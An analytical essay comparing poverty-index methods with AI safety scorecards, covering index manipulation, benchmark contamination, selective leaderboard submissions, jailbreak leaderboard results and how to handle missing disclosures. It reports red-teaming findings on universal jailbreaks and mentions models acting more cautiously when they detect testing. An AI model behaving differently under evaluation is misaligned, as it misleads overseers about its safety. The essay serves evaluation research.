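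A regulator can give an AI developer similar credit by publishing the deprivation score next to the label. In the example above, a developer with only $20,000 could fix the virus shortfall and lower the chatbot's score from 0.8 to 0.5, though the label would not change. Raising the jailbreak score from 40 to 69 would still not lower the deprivation score, since only M1 or M2 would reflect that improvement.

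### Colombia's poverty score

The people or companies being scored can distort a result, and so can those who run the index. Whoever supplies the data can falsify it, and whoever designs the index can change the rules after seeing everyone's scores.

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. The score ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100, and urban families with 47 or less qualified. Unlike an Alkire-Foster count, it was a weighted average of answers about housing, utilities, education and the members of the household, but it also had fixed weights and a cutoff. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million urban residents whom local authorities interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

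The statistical evidence of manipulated scores points mainly to local officials, who ran the interviews and processed the answers. Families also had a reason to look poorer than they were, and there were stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing other people's children for the interview.

In the first years, many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before mayoral elections. This was opportunistic but not fraudulent. Some time after July 1997, the national government gave local officials the scoring formula. From 1998 on, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap widened until 2003. There was no clear gap before 1998, and none in three national household surveys where a family's answers did not affect its benefits.

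Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same town and month with almost identical answers, and found about 415,000 people with these suspicious records. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a representative survey, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. One town recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions.

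The number of suspicious records depends on how similar records must be to count as suspicious, but the gap at 47 does not. The release of the formula is the most likely cause of the gap because the dates match so closely. Colombians were also learning at about this time that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which may explain part of the gap.

When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched, and the gap at 47 remained. In most towns, then, somebody had changed the answers to get the desired total, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would have found little wrong.

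The gap was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits the idea that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. It was smaller in towns with more community organisations and more newspaper readers, which suggests that officials cheat less when somebody is likely to notice. This second pattern is weaker evidence, because such towns may differ in other ways.

### The World Bank's Doing Business index

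Until 2020 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, which ranked countries each year by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Bank staff both collected the data and designed the index. After employees reported irregularities, the Bank hired a law firm, whose findings appear in Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

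The final draft of the 2018 edition placed China 85th, down from 78th a year earlier. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. According to Machen and colleagues, aides to the Bank's president pressed staff to find a way to improve China's position, and then the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, did the same.

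Staff first considered changing the method. Adding Hong Kong's data to China's would have raised China to 70th, 15 places above its draft rank, without changing anyone's answers. Georgieva ruled this out for political reasons. Staff also considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of a weighted average of the two, but that would have helped competing countries too.

Staff changed three data points in China's favour, after looking for ones that were open to a "reasonable question" and would have little effect on other countries. One concerned a law on secured loans that experts interpreted differently. The changes added almost a point to China's score and returned it to 78th place. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that Georgieva said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role. Machen and colleagues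 do not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

The 2020 edition used a new way of measuring the protection of minority investors. Staff had proposed the method and planned to introduce it in a later year, after consulting member countries. A director brought it forward by at least a year after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. It also lowered the scores of many other countries, though Machen and colleagues do not say how many places any country lost. The director told them that the new method was more accurate, but conceded that he may have been wrong to introduce it without notice.

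He may have been right about the accuracy. But an index designer usually has several defensible methods to choose from, and one who already knows the results can choose a method based on who gains and who loses. Staff said the late change broke the Bank's usual practice, but nobody could produce a written rule against it. This is a practical reason to fix the weights and methods in advance.

The Bank also sold governments advice on how to improve their results. Saudi Arabia was one customer, and Bank staff altered the country's data in the 2020 edition so that it would overtake Jordan at the top of a list of most improved countries. An AI evaluator that advises the companies it grades would have a similar conflict of interest.

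The World Bank paused the index in 2020 and later discontinued it. According to Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings*, the bank had rejected an independent panel's advice to drop the ranking seven years before the pause.

AI companies can also try to influence a scorecard's designers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models a company that can spend money on better AI, on training for a particular benchmark or on influencing the benchmark's weights. In the model, the return on influence grows with the stakes of the score and with how open the design process is to private pressure. The result is theoretical and doesn't describe any actual company, but it implies that a scorecard needs better protection against its own sponsors and advisers once a law refers to it.

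### Training on the test

An AI developer can raise a model's score by including the test questions in its training data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to cheat on to put a given model in first place.

On a leaderboard that averages scores, the best strategy is provably to train on the parts with the most room for improvement. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 4 points across 57 subjects, or 228 points in total. If it scores 40 out of 100 in each of its four worst subjects, perfect marks in those four would add 240 points and put it in the lead without any improvement in the other 53.

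They applied this to 22 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and to 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many subjects or tasks a typical model would have to train on to rank first.

| How the leaderboard combines results | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
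| Majority of subjects in each head-to-head comparison | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A model's mean win rate is the share of models it matches or beats on each subject, averaged over all subjects. It is hard to manipulate because a model that already beats most others in a subject gains little from a perfect score there, however many points that adds.

The median works more like a count with a cutoff. To come first, a model must score at least as high as the best rival's median on about half of the parts, and how far its scores fall above or below that level makes no difference.

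These figures describe a typical model, and a model near the top needs much less training to take first place. On MMLU, 14 per cent of the models could take first place under the average by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with 5 per cent under the mean win rate. The calculation assumes that training on a subject produces a perfect score and does not lower scores on other subjects. Real cheating is probably less effective, so the comparison between the two rules is more reliable than the exact numbers.

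With the mean win rate, as with averaged ranks, adding a new model can change the order of two others, which is a serious drawback. When Gordienko and colleagues averaged ranks in their study of voting rules, adding one weak model had this effect in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects. A designer could therefore favor a particular company by choosing which rival models to include. HELM, a family of benchmarks from Stanford, began with the mean win rate, but its 2025 capabilities leaderboard uses average scores, partly because the mean win rate depends on which models are compared.

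### Submitting many models and publishing one

A company can also gain an advantage without training on any test. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies tested many private versions of their models there and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. The researchers came from several universities and institutes and from Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

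Choosing the best of several scores biases the result upward, even if the models are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical models' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. It also said that any company may submit as many versions as the site has room for. The first point is correct but does not answer the objection, because a company that picks the best of many scores is exploiting that noise. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, about what the experiment had, the best of two identical models will score 6 points too high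 on average, the best of ten 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 or 20 versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply from the operator's side, puts the effect at about a tenth of that, based on a simulation with identical models. Arena, as the operator now calls itself, adds that the bias fades quickly as users cast new votes on the published model. New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of having tried 27 truly different versions on the leaderboard's own users and released the one they liked best.

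The software developer Simon Willison objected that the operator's replies ignored this selection, and that the unpublished scores would have shown the public how well each company was doing. Arena has since promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the published model's score as "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes.

Private testing also gives companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and raised the share taken from the leaderboard from zero to 70 per cent. Their model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks. Training on many similar questions was enough to produce this gain, without the exact test questions.

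A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. If it acts more cautiously in tests than in ordinary use, its scores will make it look safer than it is, even if nobody at the company has cheated. Unlike training on the test, this problem can affect scores on questions the model has never seen.

None of this shows that AI benchmark results are generally worthless. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares capability estimates from two groups of benchmarks, one that developers seemed to optimise for and one that they did not. The estimates differ by only 0.12 units on the paper's scale, not much more than under a random split. The paper finds no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them selectively. This is reassuring about broad capability estimates from many benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about single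 leaderboards and no evidence about safety scorecards, which usually rest on fewer tests.

### Cheap points in the AI Safety Index

Some indicators are easy to satisfy without misreporting anything. *Are We Ready for AI?* argues that governments "invest for the index" by publishing glossy strategies, chasing patents and setting up showcase institutions. The paper explains the incentive plausibly but does not measure how often governments act on it.

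The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has several indicators of this kind. Five of the ten in information sharing record voluntary steps:

- reporting to the G7 group of countries on AI safety practices
- signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI
- signing the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul
- returning the institute's own survey
- endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe

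If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, these five indicators would make up one-twelfth of the overall score. Two of the four existential safety indicators, such as a company's strategy and its technical research, would together count for the same, even though a research programme takes years and a company can sign a document in an afternoon.

A company can sign a safety commitment without keeping it. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework, but Z.ai and Mistral signed and have not published one, according to the Future of Life Institute.

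The reviewers do not seem to have given much credit for signatures, however. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code but got a D- for information sharing, the same grade as DeepSeek, which signed neither. Z.ai returned the survey, and its chief executive was the only one of the nine to endorse the statement on superintelligence. It got a D, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which did none of these things. Expert judgement has an advantage here, because fixed weights would have awarded points for the signatures automatically.

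The survey may matter more. The five companies that returned it are the top five in the overall ranking. xAI did not return it, for the first time since the first edition, and dropped from fourth place to seventh. The survey probably did not cause all of this, because companies that take safety seriously are also more likely to answer it. But the answers also count as evidence in other domains, such as governance and risk assessment, so a company that doesn't answer can lose points in several places.

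Disclosure is useful in itself, which is a good reply to the complaint that it earns developers easy points. The Future of Life Institute argues that published system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot, let outsiders check whether safeguards work as the company says. Incident reports let other developers learn from a failure before they repeat it. Disclosure can also expose a weakness, as when OpenAI's survey response revealed that the company has no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

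That reply supports the survey and the reports better than it supports the pledges, because a report, unlike a signature, contains facts that somebody can check. But the institute cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official statements are true, so a company could get credit for describing a safeguard that hardly works. The institute could reduce the value of empty promises by recording a pledge only after the company has kept it. Z.ai and Mistral would then get no credit for their Seoul pledges.

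### Defences and their costs

**Hidden test items** stop a developer from training on the exact questions, but not for long if the developer runs its model on its own servers, where it can see every prompt an evaluator sends. Evaluators then have to keep writing new items, which is expensive. The ArenaHard experiment also shows that a developer can gain a lot by training on similar questions. Hiding more items makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones, too.

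Must-pass minimums prevent a company from leaving its worst problem unfixed. In the example with four tests, a company can escape the high-risk label for as little as $35,000 without fixing jailbreaks. If the jailbreak test is compulsory, the lowest cost rises to $105,000, which covers fixing jailbreaks and personal data but not the virus problem. Making the virus test compulsory too raises the cost only to $110,000.

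Each compulsory test moves the scorecard closer to the union rule, under which a single faulty result can classify a system as high risk. It also makes cheating on that test more profitable. Leaked prompts save the company $10,000 when the jailbreak test is not compulsory and $80,000 when it is, because the company would then have to make a repair it could otherwise avoid. Compulsory tests therefore need better protection than the other tests on the scorecard.

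Audits make cheating risky. If cheating saves $80,000 and an auditor retests one company in ten with new prompts, the penalty has to be more than $800,000 before honesty is cheaper, even if the auditor catches every cheat it retests. A penalty that large may be hard to achieve for a scorecard that can only threaten bad publicity. The auditor also needs access to the model that customers use, not a version prepared for the test.

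The Colombian and World Bank cases show what an audit has to cover. In Colombia, comparing records with each other and with an unrelated survey exposed fraud that checking the totals would mostly have missed. World Bank staff audited Azerbaijan's data and confirmed most of the reforms behind its score, but still had to leave three of them out. Machen and colleagues therefore recommend auditors from outside the team, open data, and approval by more than one senior manager for any change of method. They also suggest keeping the rankings from everyone outside the team until the report is final, which would have made it harder to press for a higher ranking for China.

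Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Developers that must publish their failures may test less often on public leaderboards, but the leaderboards would lose little, because they showed only the best of those scores.

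Evidence from Colombia gives some support to **secret weights**, since the gap at 47 appeared only after officials had the formula. But officials had already exploited the system by timing the interviews. Companies can also learn roughly what a formula rewards from their own results. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of AI companies and benchmarks, no company can see how much each benchmark depends on skills such as coding or safety. Companies that follow the scores still invest in a different mix of skills from the one users need, and late in the simulation they invest too little in safety. This result depends largely on how the simulation sets the weights, but it shows that secrecy does not correct a badly weighted benchmark.

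Secret weights also protect designers from scrutiny. The World Bank's staff could show that the late change broke with usual practice. If the weights had been secret, nobody outside the team could have noticed a change. A company that faces legal duties because of a secret formula could also fairly complain that it cannot check or contest the decision.

Random weights avoid some of these problems if the designer publishes a range in advance and holds a public draw after the tests. But they don't change the incentives when the overall score is a weighted average. If the weight on jailbreaks is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, an extra point on jailbreaks adds 0.3 to the expected overall score, the same as with a fixed weight of 0.3.

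Random weights do make a difference when there is a cutoff. After the $35,000 repair, the chatbot's only shortfall is in jailbreaks, so its deprivation score equals the weight of that test. If that weight is drawn uniformly from 0.15 to 0.45, the chatbot has a one in six chance of reaching the cutoff of 0.4, which gives its developer a reason to improve jailbreak resistance as well. However, whether some systems count as high risk then depends on luck, and results from different years are harder to compare.

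Outcome data record what happens after a system is in use, which is harder to manipulate than a test result. However, they arrive late, and a popular system will have more incidents than an obscure one even if the popular system is safer. Relying on them can also put companies that disclose incidents at a disadvantage. OpenAI published nine reports on malicious uses of its models between February 2024 and February 2026, while the Future of Life Institute found no such reports from Mistral. A scorecard that only counted published incidents would rate OpenAI as more dangerous than Mistral and give both companies a reason to publish less. An evaluator can reduce these biases by collecting incidents from courts, hospitals and journalists as well as from the companies, and by dividing the number of incidents by how much people use each system.

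## Where the poverty model fits AI risk and where it fails

A weighted count works well for harm that builds up from several moderate problems in one system, but poorly for harm that a single failure can cause. It can also rank systems wrongly when one property, such as a model's knowledge of viruses, determines whether another matters.

### A register of ten systems

An organization that runs many AI systems may want to know how many are high risk and why, much as a ministry wants to know how many households are poor and why. Suppose a city council checks ten systems for five shortfalls, each with a weight of 0.2, and sets the overall cutoff k at 0.4. One of the shortfalls, "hidden instructions", means that text planted in a document can take control of the system.

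| System | Unequal errors between groups | No human review | No usable logs | Data leaks | Hidden instructions | Score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | **yes** |
| Benefit claims | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | **yes** |
| Parking appeals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | **yes** |
| Job applications | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | **yes** |
| Housing chatbot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | **yes** |
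| School places | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | no |
| Translation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | no |
| Library chatbot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | no |
| Traffic lights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Pothole detection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Half the systems are high risk (H = 0.5) and their average score is 0.52 (A), so M0, which is H × A, is 0.26. Missing logs account for 31 per cent of M0, unequal errors and missing human review for 23 per cent each, data leaks for 15 per cent and hidden instructions for 8 per cent.

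The breakdown helps the council decide what to fix. Missing logs and unequal errors each affect four systems. Adding logs to all four would take parking appeals and job applications off the high-risk list and lower M0 to 0.14. Correcting the unequal errors would take only job applications off the list and lower M0 to 0.18. But the breakdown would mislead the council's security team. Three systems are vulnerable to hidden instructions and three lack human review, but hidden instructions contribute only a third as much to M0 because censoring removes the translation system and the library chatbot.

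Counting makes sense here because the shortfalls make each other worse. If the benefits system makes more mistakes about one group, a human reviewer might notice, and logs would let an auditor find the mistakes later. Without a reviewer or logs, the errors can continue for years. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures in a complex, tightly connected system interact and end in catastrophe. The theory is a good reason to look at all of a system's weaknesses together, but a weaker reason to add them up, because a sum gives each shortfall the same weight whether or not it interacts with the others.

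The method also suits the form of much AI safety data. For example, MLCommons sorts the results of its draft jailbreak benchmark into five grade bands. Like the types of toilet in the two villages, these bands have an order but no natural numerical values.

Whole portfolios may also be worth assessing. AIGI (2025), an AI governance research group at the University of Oxford, points out that discussions of risk management often concern one company's procedures, although society accepts the risk from all companies combined. H and A describe a portfolio well when each system does its own harm, as the council's systems do, but badly when someone who wants to cause harm can choose which system to use.

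### The weakest link

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI risks, measured how easily an attacker could get dangerous help from four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 expert-guided ones. The requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

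| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that everybody's security depends on the weakest models within an attacker's reach, because a person whom one model refuses will probably try another. (The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but by the technical report's definition it need only work in one.)

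A headcount doesn't show which fix would make the cheapest attack more expensive. If one universal jailbreak makes a model high risk, the headcount ratio (H) is 50 per cent for these four models, and fixing either Grok or Gemini would lower it to 25 per cent. But fixing Grok would raise the cost of the cheapest attack from $58 to $278, while fixing Gemini would leave it at $58.

A middle cutoff can also miss a model's severe failure in one domain. If each of the five domains has a weight of 0.2 and k is 0.4, a model that gives reliable help with biological weapons but passes the other four domains scores 0.2 and is not labeled high risk.

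The weakest-link argument is more convincing across models than across the domains of one model. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found about as many as before, or more. The change removes one source of help for someone who wants to make a pathogen, though not for someone who wants to build a bomb. A count can therefore reasonably record it as partial progress, provided nobody takes that to mean the model is safe.

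The two zeros also need careful reading because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which can be more powerful. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The dollar figures depend on FAR.AI's toolkit, though other ways of estimating the cost gave the same ranking.

The union rule would catch a severe failure that a count would miss, but it flags nearly every system when the list of indicators is long. If a system has an independent 5 per cent chance of falling short on each indicator, then with five indicators the rule will flag 23 per cent of systems. It will flag 85 per cent with 37 indicators, as in the AI Safety Index, and 96 per cent with 65, as in SaferAI's ratings.

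The result also depends on where the evaluator sets each cutoff. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that all the models are still vulnerable. One took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biology requests and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. If any successful jailbreak counted as a shortfall, the union rule would flag every model in the talk. If only jailbreaks that took less than an hour counted, this model would fall short on the other harmful requests but not on the biology ones.

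The union rule therefore works best with a short list of severe failures and a high standard of evidence for each. Alkire and Foster accept it for poverty under similar conditions. AI companies' safety frameworks follow this pattern. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they typically cover a few severe and irreversible risks and set thresholds at which a company may pause a model's release or further development. However, AIGI's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that the frameworks often don't explain how the companies chose the thresholds or how test results translate into the severity and likelihood of harm.

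### Capability and safeguards

A weakly guarded model is a serious danger only if it knows enough to help, and even a very capable model may do little harm if its safeguards hold. In Chin's account of biological and chemical weapons, a model's capability is a hazard that becomes a disaster only through a chain of further steps. When every step has to succeed, the chance of harm is the product of the chances of each step. If a jailbreak works one time in 50, and the answer would let a novice succeed one time in ten, the chance per attempt is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Halving either number halves the risk, and the risk is zero if either number is zero.

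Adding shortfalls can get such cases wrong. Suppose an evaluator gives six indicators equal weight and sets k at one-half.

| | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability in biology | 0 | 1 |
| Weak safeguards in biology | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous ability in chemistry | 0 | 0 |
| Weak safeguards in chemistry | 1 | 0 |
| Dangerous ability in hacking | 0 | 0 |
| Weak safeguards in hacking | 1 | 0 |
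| **Deprivation score** | **3/6, high risk** | **2/6, not high risk** |
| **Domains with both an ability and weak safeguards** | **0** | **1** |

Model S will answer any question but contains no dangerous knowledge. Model T can help someone make a biological weapon and has few safeguards to prevent this, yet it gets a better score than Model S.

Different weights do not solve the problem. *Multidimensional poverty measurement* (Permanyer and Riffe, 2015) proves that, with four or more indicators, no weights and cutoff can produce a rule such as "high risk if it falls short on both indicators 1 and 2, or on both 3 and 4". A rule that counts a system as high risk if it combines dangerous ability with weak safeguards in the same field, either biology or hacking, has this form. It leads to the same contradiction as the earlier rule that required any one dangerous capability and any one weak safeguard.

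They also measured how much this matters for poverty, using 761,909 households in 48 developing countries. Under one alternative rule, a household is poor only if it has every deprivation in at least one dimension, such as both health deprivations. This rule and the MPI's weighted count gave different results for 24 per cent of households in an average country, although their national M0 values had a correlation of 0.95.

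The alternative rule also has a serious flaw. A household with one deprivation in health, one in education and five in living standards would not count as poor, because it avoids one deprivation in each dimension. Permanyer and Riffe acknowledge that such rules do not suit every purpose. An AI scorecard should pair only the items that depend on each other and count the rest.

Recent results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra illustrate why capability and safeguards need to be measured for the same danger. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that the model beat the most difficult simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the model's safeguards at 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological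 ones. Together, these results suggest a highly capable model with strong safeguards, but the capability is in hacking and the safeguards are against chemical and biological weapons. Neither source reports both capability and safeguards for the same danger.

A low success rate per attempt can also become a high one if an attacker keeps trying. If attempts were independent, a 2.9 per cent chance of success would grow to 25 per cent over ten attempts and 77 per cent over 50. A provider that blocks the attacker after five attempts would limit the chance to 14 per cent. This is one reason to assess the whole service, not only the model.

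GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends stricter safeguards as a model's ability to help with biological weapons rises. It also asks developers to report separately on each major way they offer a model, since the protections may differ. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute likewise expects safeguards to become more important as AI advances. Both positions fit a table that sets capability against safeguards better than a score that adds them together.

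### CORTEX, a formula that adds

*CORTEX*, the proposal that sorts 29 types of AI vulnerability into five tiers, uses a weighted sum with adjustable weights:

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

Every term runs from 0 to 1. U combines how often a failure occurs with how much harm it does. C stands for the sensitivity of the setting, G for the level of oversight the system requires, T for technical exposure, E for exposure to the public, and R for the risk that remains after safeguards.

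The formula multiplies likelihood by impact inside U but adds the other terms. For a general-purpose assistant, *CORTEX* sets the other five terms between 0.60 and 0.75, and together they contribute 0.4375 to every score. The assistant's scores can therefore range only from 0.44, for a vulnerability with a likelihood of zero, to 0.79, for the worst possible vulnerability. None can reach the "Minimal" tier, which ends at 0.30, or the "Critical" tier, which begins at 0.85. Perfect safeguards would reduce R from 0.60 to 0 but lower a score by just 0.09. The score for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes control of the assistant, would fall from 0.756 to 0.666 and still count as "Moderate".

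Because the assistant's vulnerabilities differ only in U, changing the weights can move them to different tiers but cannot change their order. If U had a weight of 0.70 and the other terms shrank in proportion, discriminatory outcomes would rise from 0.77 ("High") to 0.87 ("Critical"), and feedback loop abuse would fall from 0.44 ("Low") to 0.20 ("Minimal").

There is little evidence for the default weights. The paper describes them as a balanced profile for public-facing systems that are not critical to safety, which is a judgement. It uses its database of more than 1,200 incidents to estimate likelihoods, not to set the weights. Its simulations draw thousands of random values for the inputs but keep the weights fixed, so the narrow spread of the results does not show how the scores would change under other weights. The paper also does not compare the scores with harm that later occurred,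 and it leaves alternative weights, such as a set for healthcare, to future work.

The discussion of the simulations also conflicts with the formula. According to the paper, lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised some scores by 0.02 to 0.03, but under the formula they would fall by 0.0075. The paper does acknowledge that organisations underreport incidents, that its impact scores rely heavily on expert opinion and that a single number for safeguards is crude. For now, a CORTEX score is best read as a record of its user's assumptions.

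### When a company does not answer

An AI company often decides what to disclose, whereas a family usually has no say in what a household survey asks. The company may withhold an answer because it knows the answer is bad. Suppose a scorecard has five equally weighted indicators and the cutoff k is 0.4. A company passes two, falls short on one and discloses nothing about the other two. Its score is 0.2 if the missing answers count as passes, which is below the cutoff, and 0.6 if they count as failures, which is above it.

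| Treatment of the two missing answers | Deprivation score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Count silence as a shortfall | 3/5 = 0.60 | yes |
| Drop the two indicators and reweight the rest | 1/3 = 0.33 | no |
| Report a range | 0.20 to 0.60 | undecided |

Dropping the indicators rewards concealment. If the company knows that it falls short on both, it would score 0.60 and be labeled high risk if it answered honestly, but it avoids that label by not answering.

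If an unreported result counts as a shortfall, a company gains nothing by hiding a bad result and has a reason to publish a good one. Continued silence then becomes stronger evidence of a problem. But this rule also penalises companies for gaps they did not cause. Gray Swan runs its own tests, and its newest model reports contain between 8 and 16 results each. Counting a shortfall wherever one model lacks a result that another has would penalise a company for Gray Swan's choice of tests.

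A range of possible scores is the most honest summary because it separates what the evaluator knows from what it assumes. But a range does not always produce a label, and a company might withhold answers if it prefers "undecided" to "high risk". A regulator could publish the range at once, set a deadline for answers, and then count only refusals as shortfalls. The regulator should test missing items itself where it can, and keep reporting a range for any gaps it caused.

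### Few systems, which change in response

The MPI covers 6.3 billion people, so one household hardly affects its results. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, so reclassifying one of them moves H by 11 percentage points. In FAR.AI's test of four models, reclassifying one model moves H by 25 points. With so few companies or models, a list of their names and shortfalls is more informative than H or A. Percentages become useful only for larger groups, such as the 54 models in Gray Swan's tests of chemical and biological safeguards.

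The set of AI systems being scored also changes quickly. A poverty trend follows a country's population, most of which is the same from one survey to the next, while Grok 4.5 is a different model from Grok 4.3. H may fall because developers improved their systems, because they withdrew bad ones, or because the evaluator added good ones.

Companies also respond to the test itself. FAR.AI privately gave the affected companies full transcripts of successful jailbreaks, which helps them repair the weaknesses but makes the same attacks a poorer measure next time, since a company might block those and leave similar ones open. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private and collects new attacks through public competitions. In one of these competitions, in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8 per cent succeeded. Household surveys rarely need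 new questions for this reason, because few families change how they live in response to the index.

### Four alternatives compared

The systems below are invented. They are scored from 0 to 100 on five indicators, and a higher score means a safer system. A model that cannot help much with dangerous viruses scores high on "limited virus ability". Any score below 60 is a shortfall.

| System | Limited virus ability | Virus safeguards | Privacy | Accuracy | Record-keeping |
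|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assistant | 20 | 95 | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| General chatbot | 20 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Homework helper | 90 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Travel assistant | 90 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The general chatbot is the main danger because it can help with viruses and has weak safeguards. The homework helper has several moderate problems, but it ranks as the worst of the four systems under both an ordinary average and a count with equal weights and a cutoff (k) of 0.5. The count does not flag the chatbot at all.

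| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Weighted count | Must-pass safeguards, then the count | Capability against safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assistant | 72 | 63.5 | 0.2, no | no | high and strong: no |
| General chatbot | 64 | 53.5 | 0.4, no | **yes** | high and weak: **yes** |
| Homework helper | 60 | 55.8 | 0.6, **yes** | **yes** | low and weak: no |
| Travel assistant | 74 | 71.3 | 0.2, no | **yes** | low and weak: no |

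**Separate scores with no total** keep all the information in the first table. They are enough when one system is better on everything. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Gemini 4 Neon on all three results that Gray Swan shows for both, so no weighting of those results could reverse their order. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, gives each model one score for harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests, so readers can spot a model that looks safe only because it refuses too much. But separate scores leave readers to decide which systems count as high risk, and even Scale Labs ranks the models by one of its two scores.

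The geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores, correctly ranks the general chatbot last, though by only 2.3 points. It also lowers the laboratory assistant's score by 8.5 points because of an ability that its safeguards control. HiveTrace ranks filters that screen AI content by the harmonic mean, which penalises uneven scores more heavily. A filter that blocks everything catches 100 per cent of harmful content and passes 0 per cent of safe content, so its ordinary average would be 50 but its harmonic mean is 0. Both methods need scores with a meaningful zero, so neither suits letter grades.

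A must-pass minimum on virus safeguards flags the chatbot, and the count that follows would flag the homework helper even without that minimum. The minimum also flags the travel assistant, which has little dangerous knowledge to protect. That false alarm might be acceptable if safeguards are cheap or if the evaluator doubts its own tests of ability.

The table of capability against safeguards gives the right answer on viruses for all four systems, but it leaves out the homework helper's poor privacy and accuracy. An evaluator can combine it with a count of the other three indicators, each with a weight of one-third. The chatbot is then high risk because of viruses, and the homework helper because it scores 2/3 on the count. The other two systems are not high risk.

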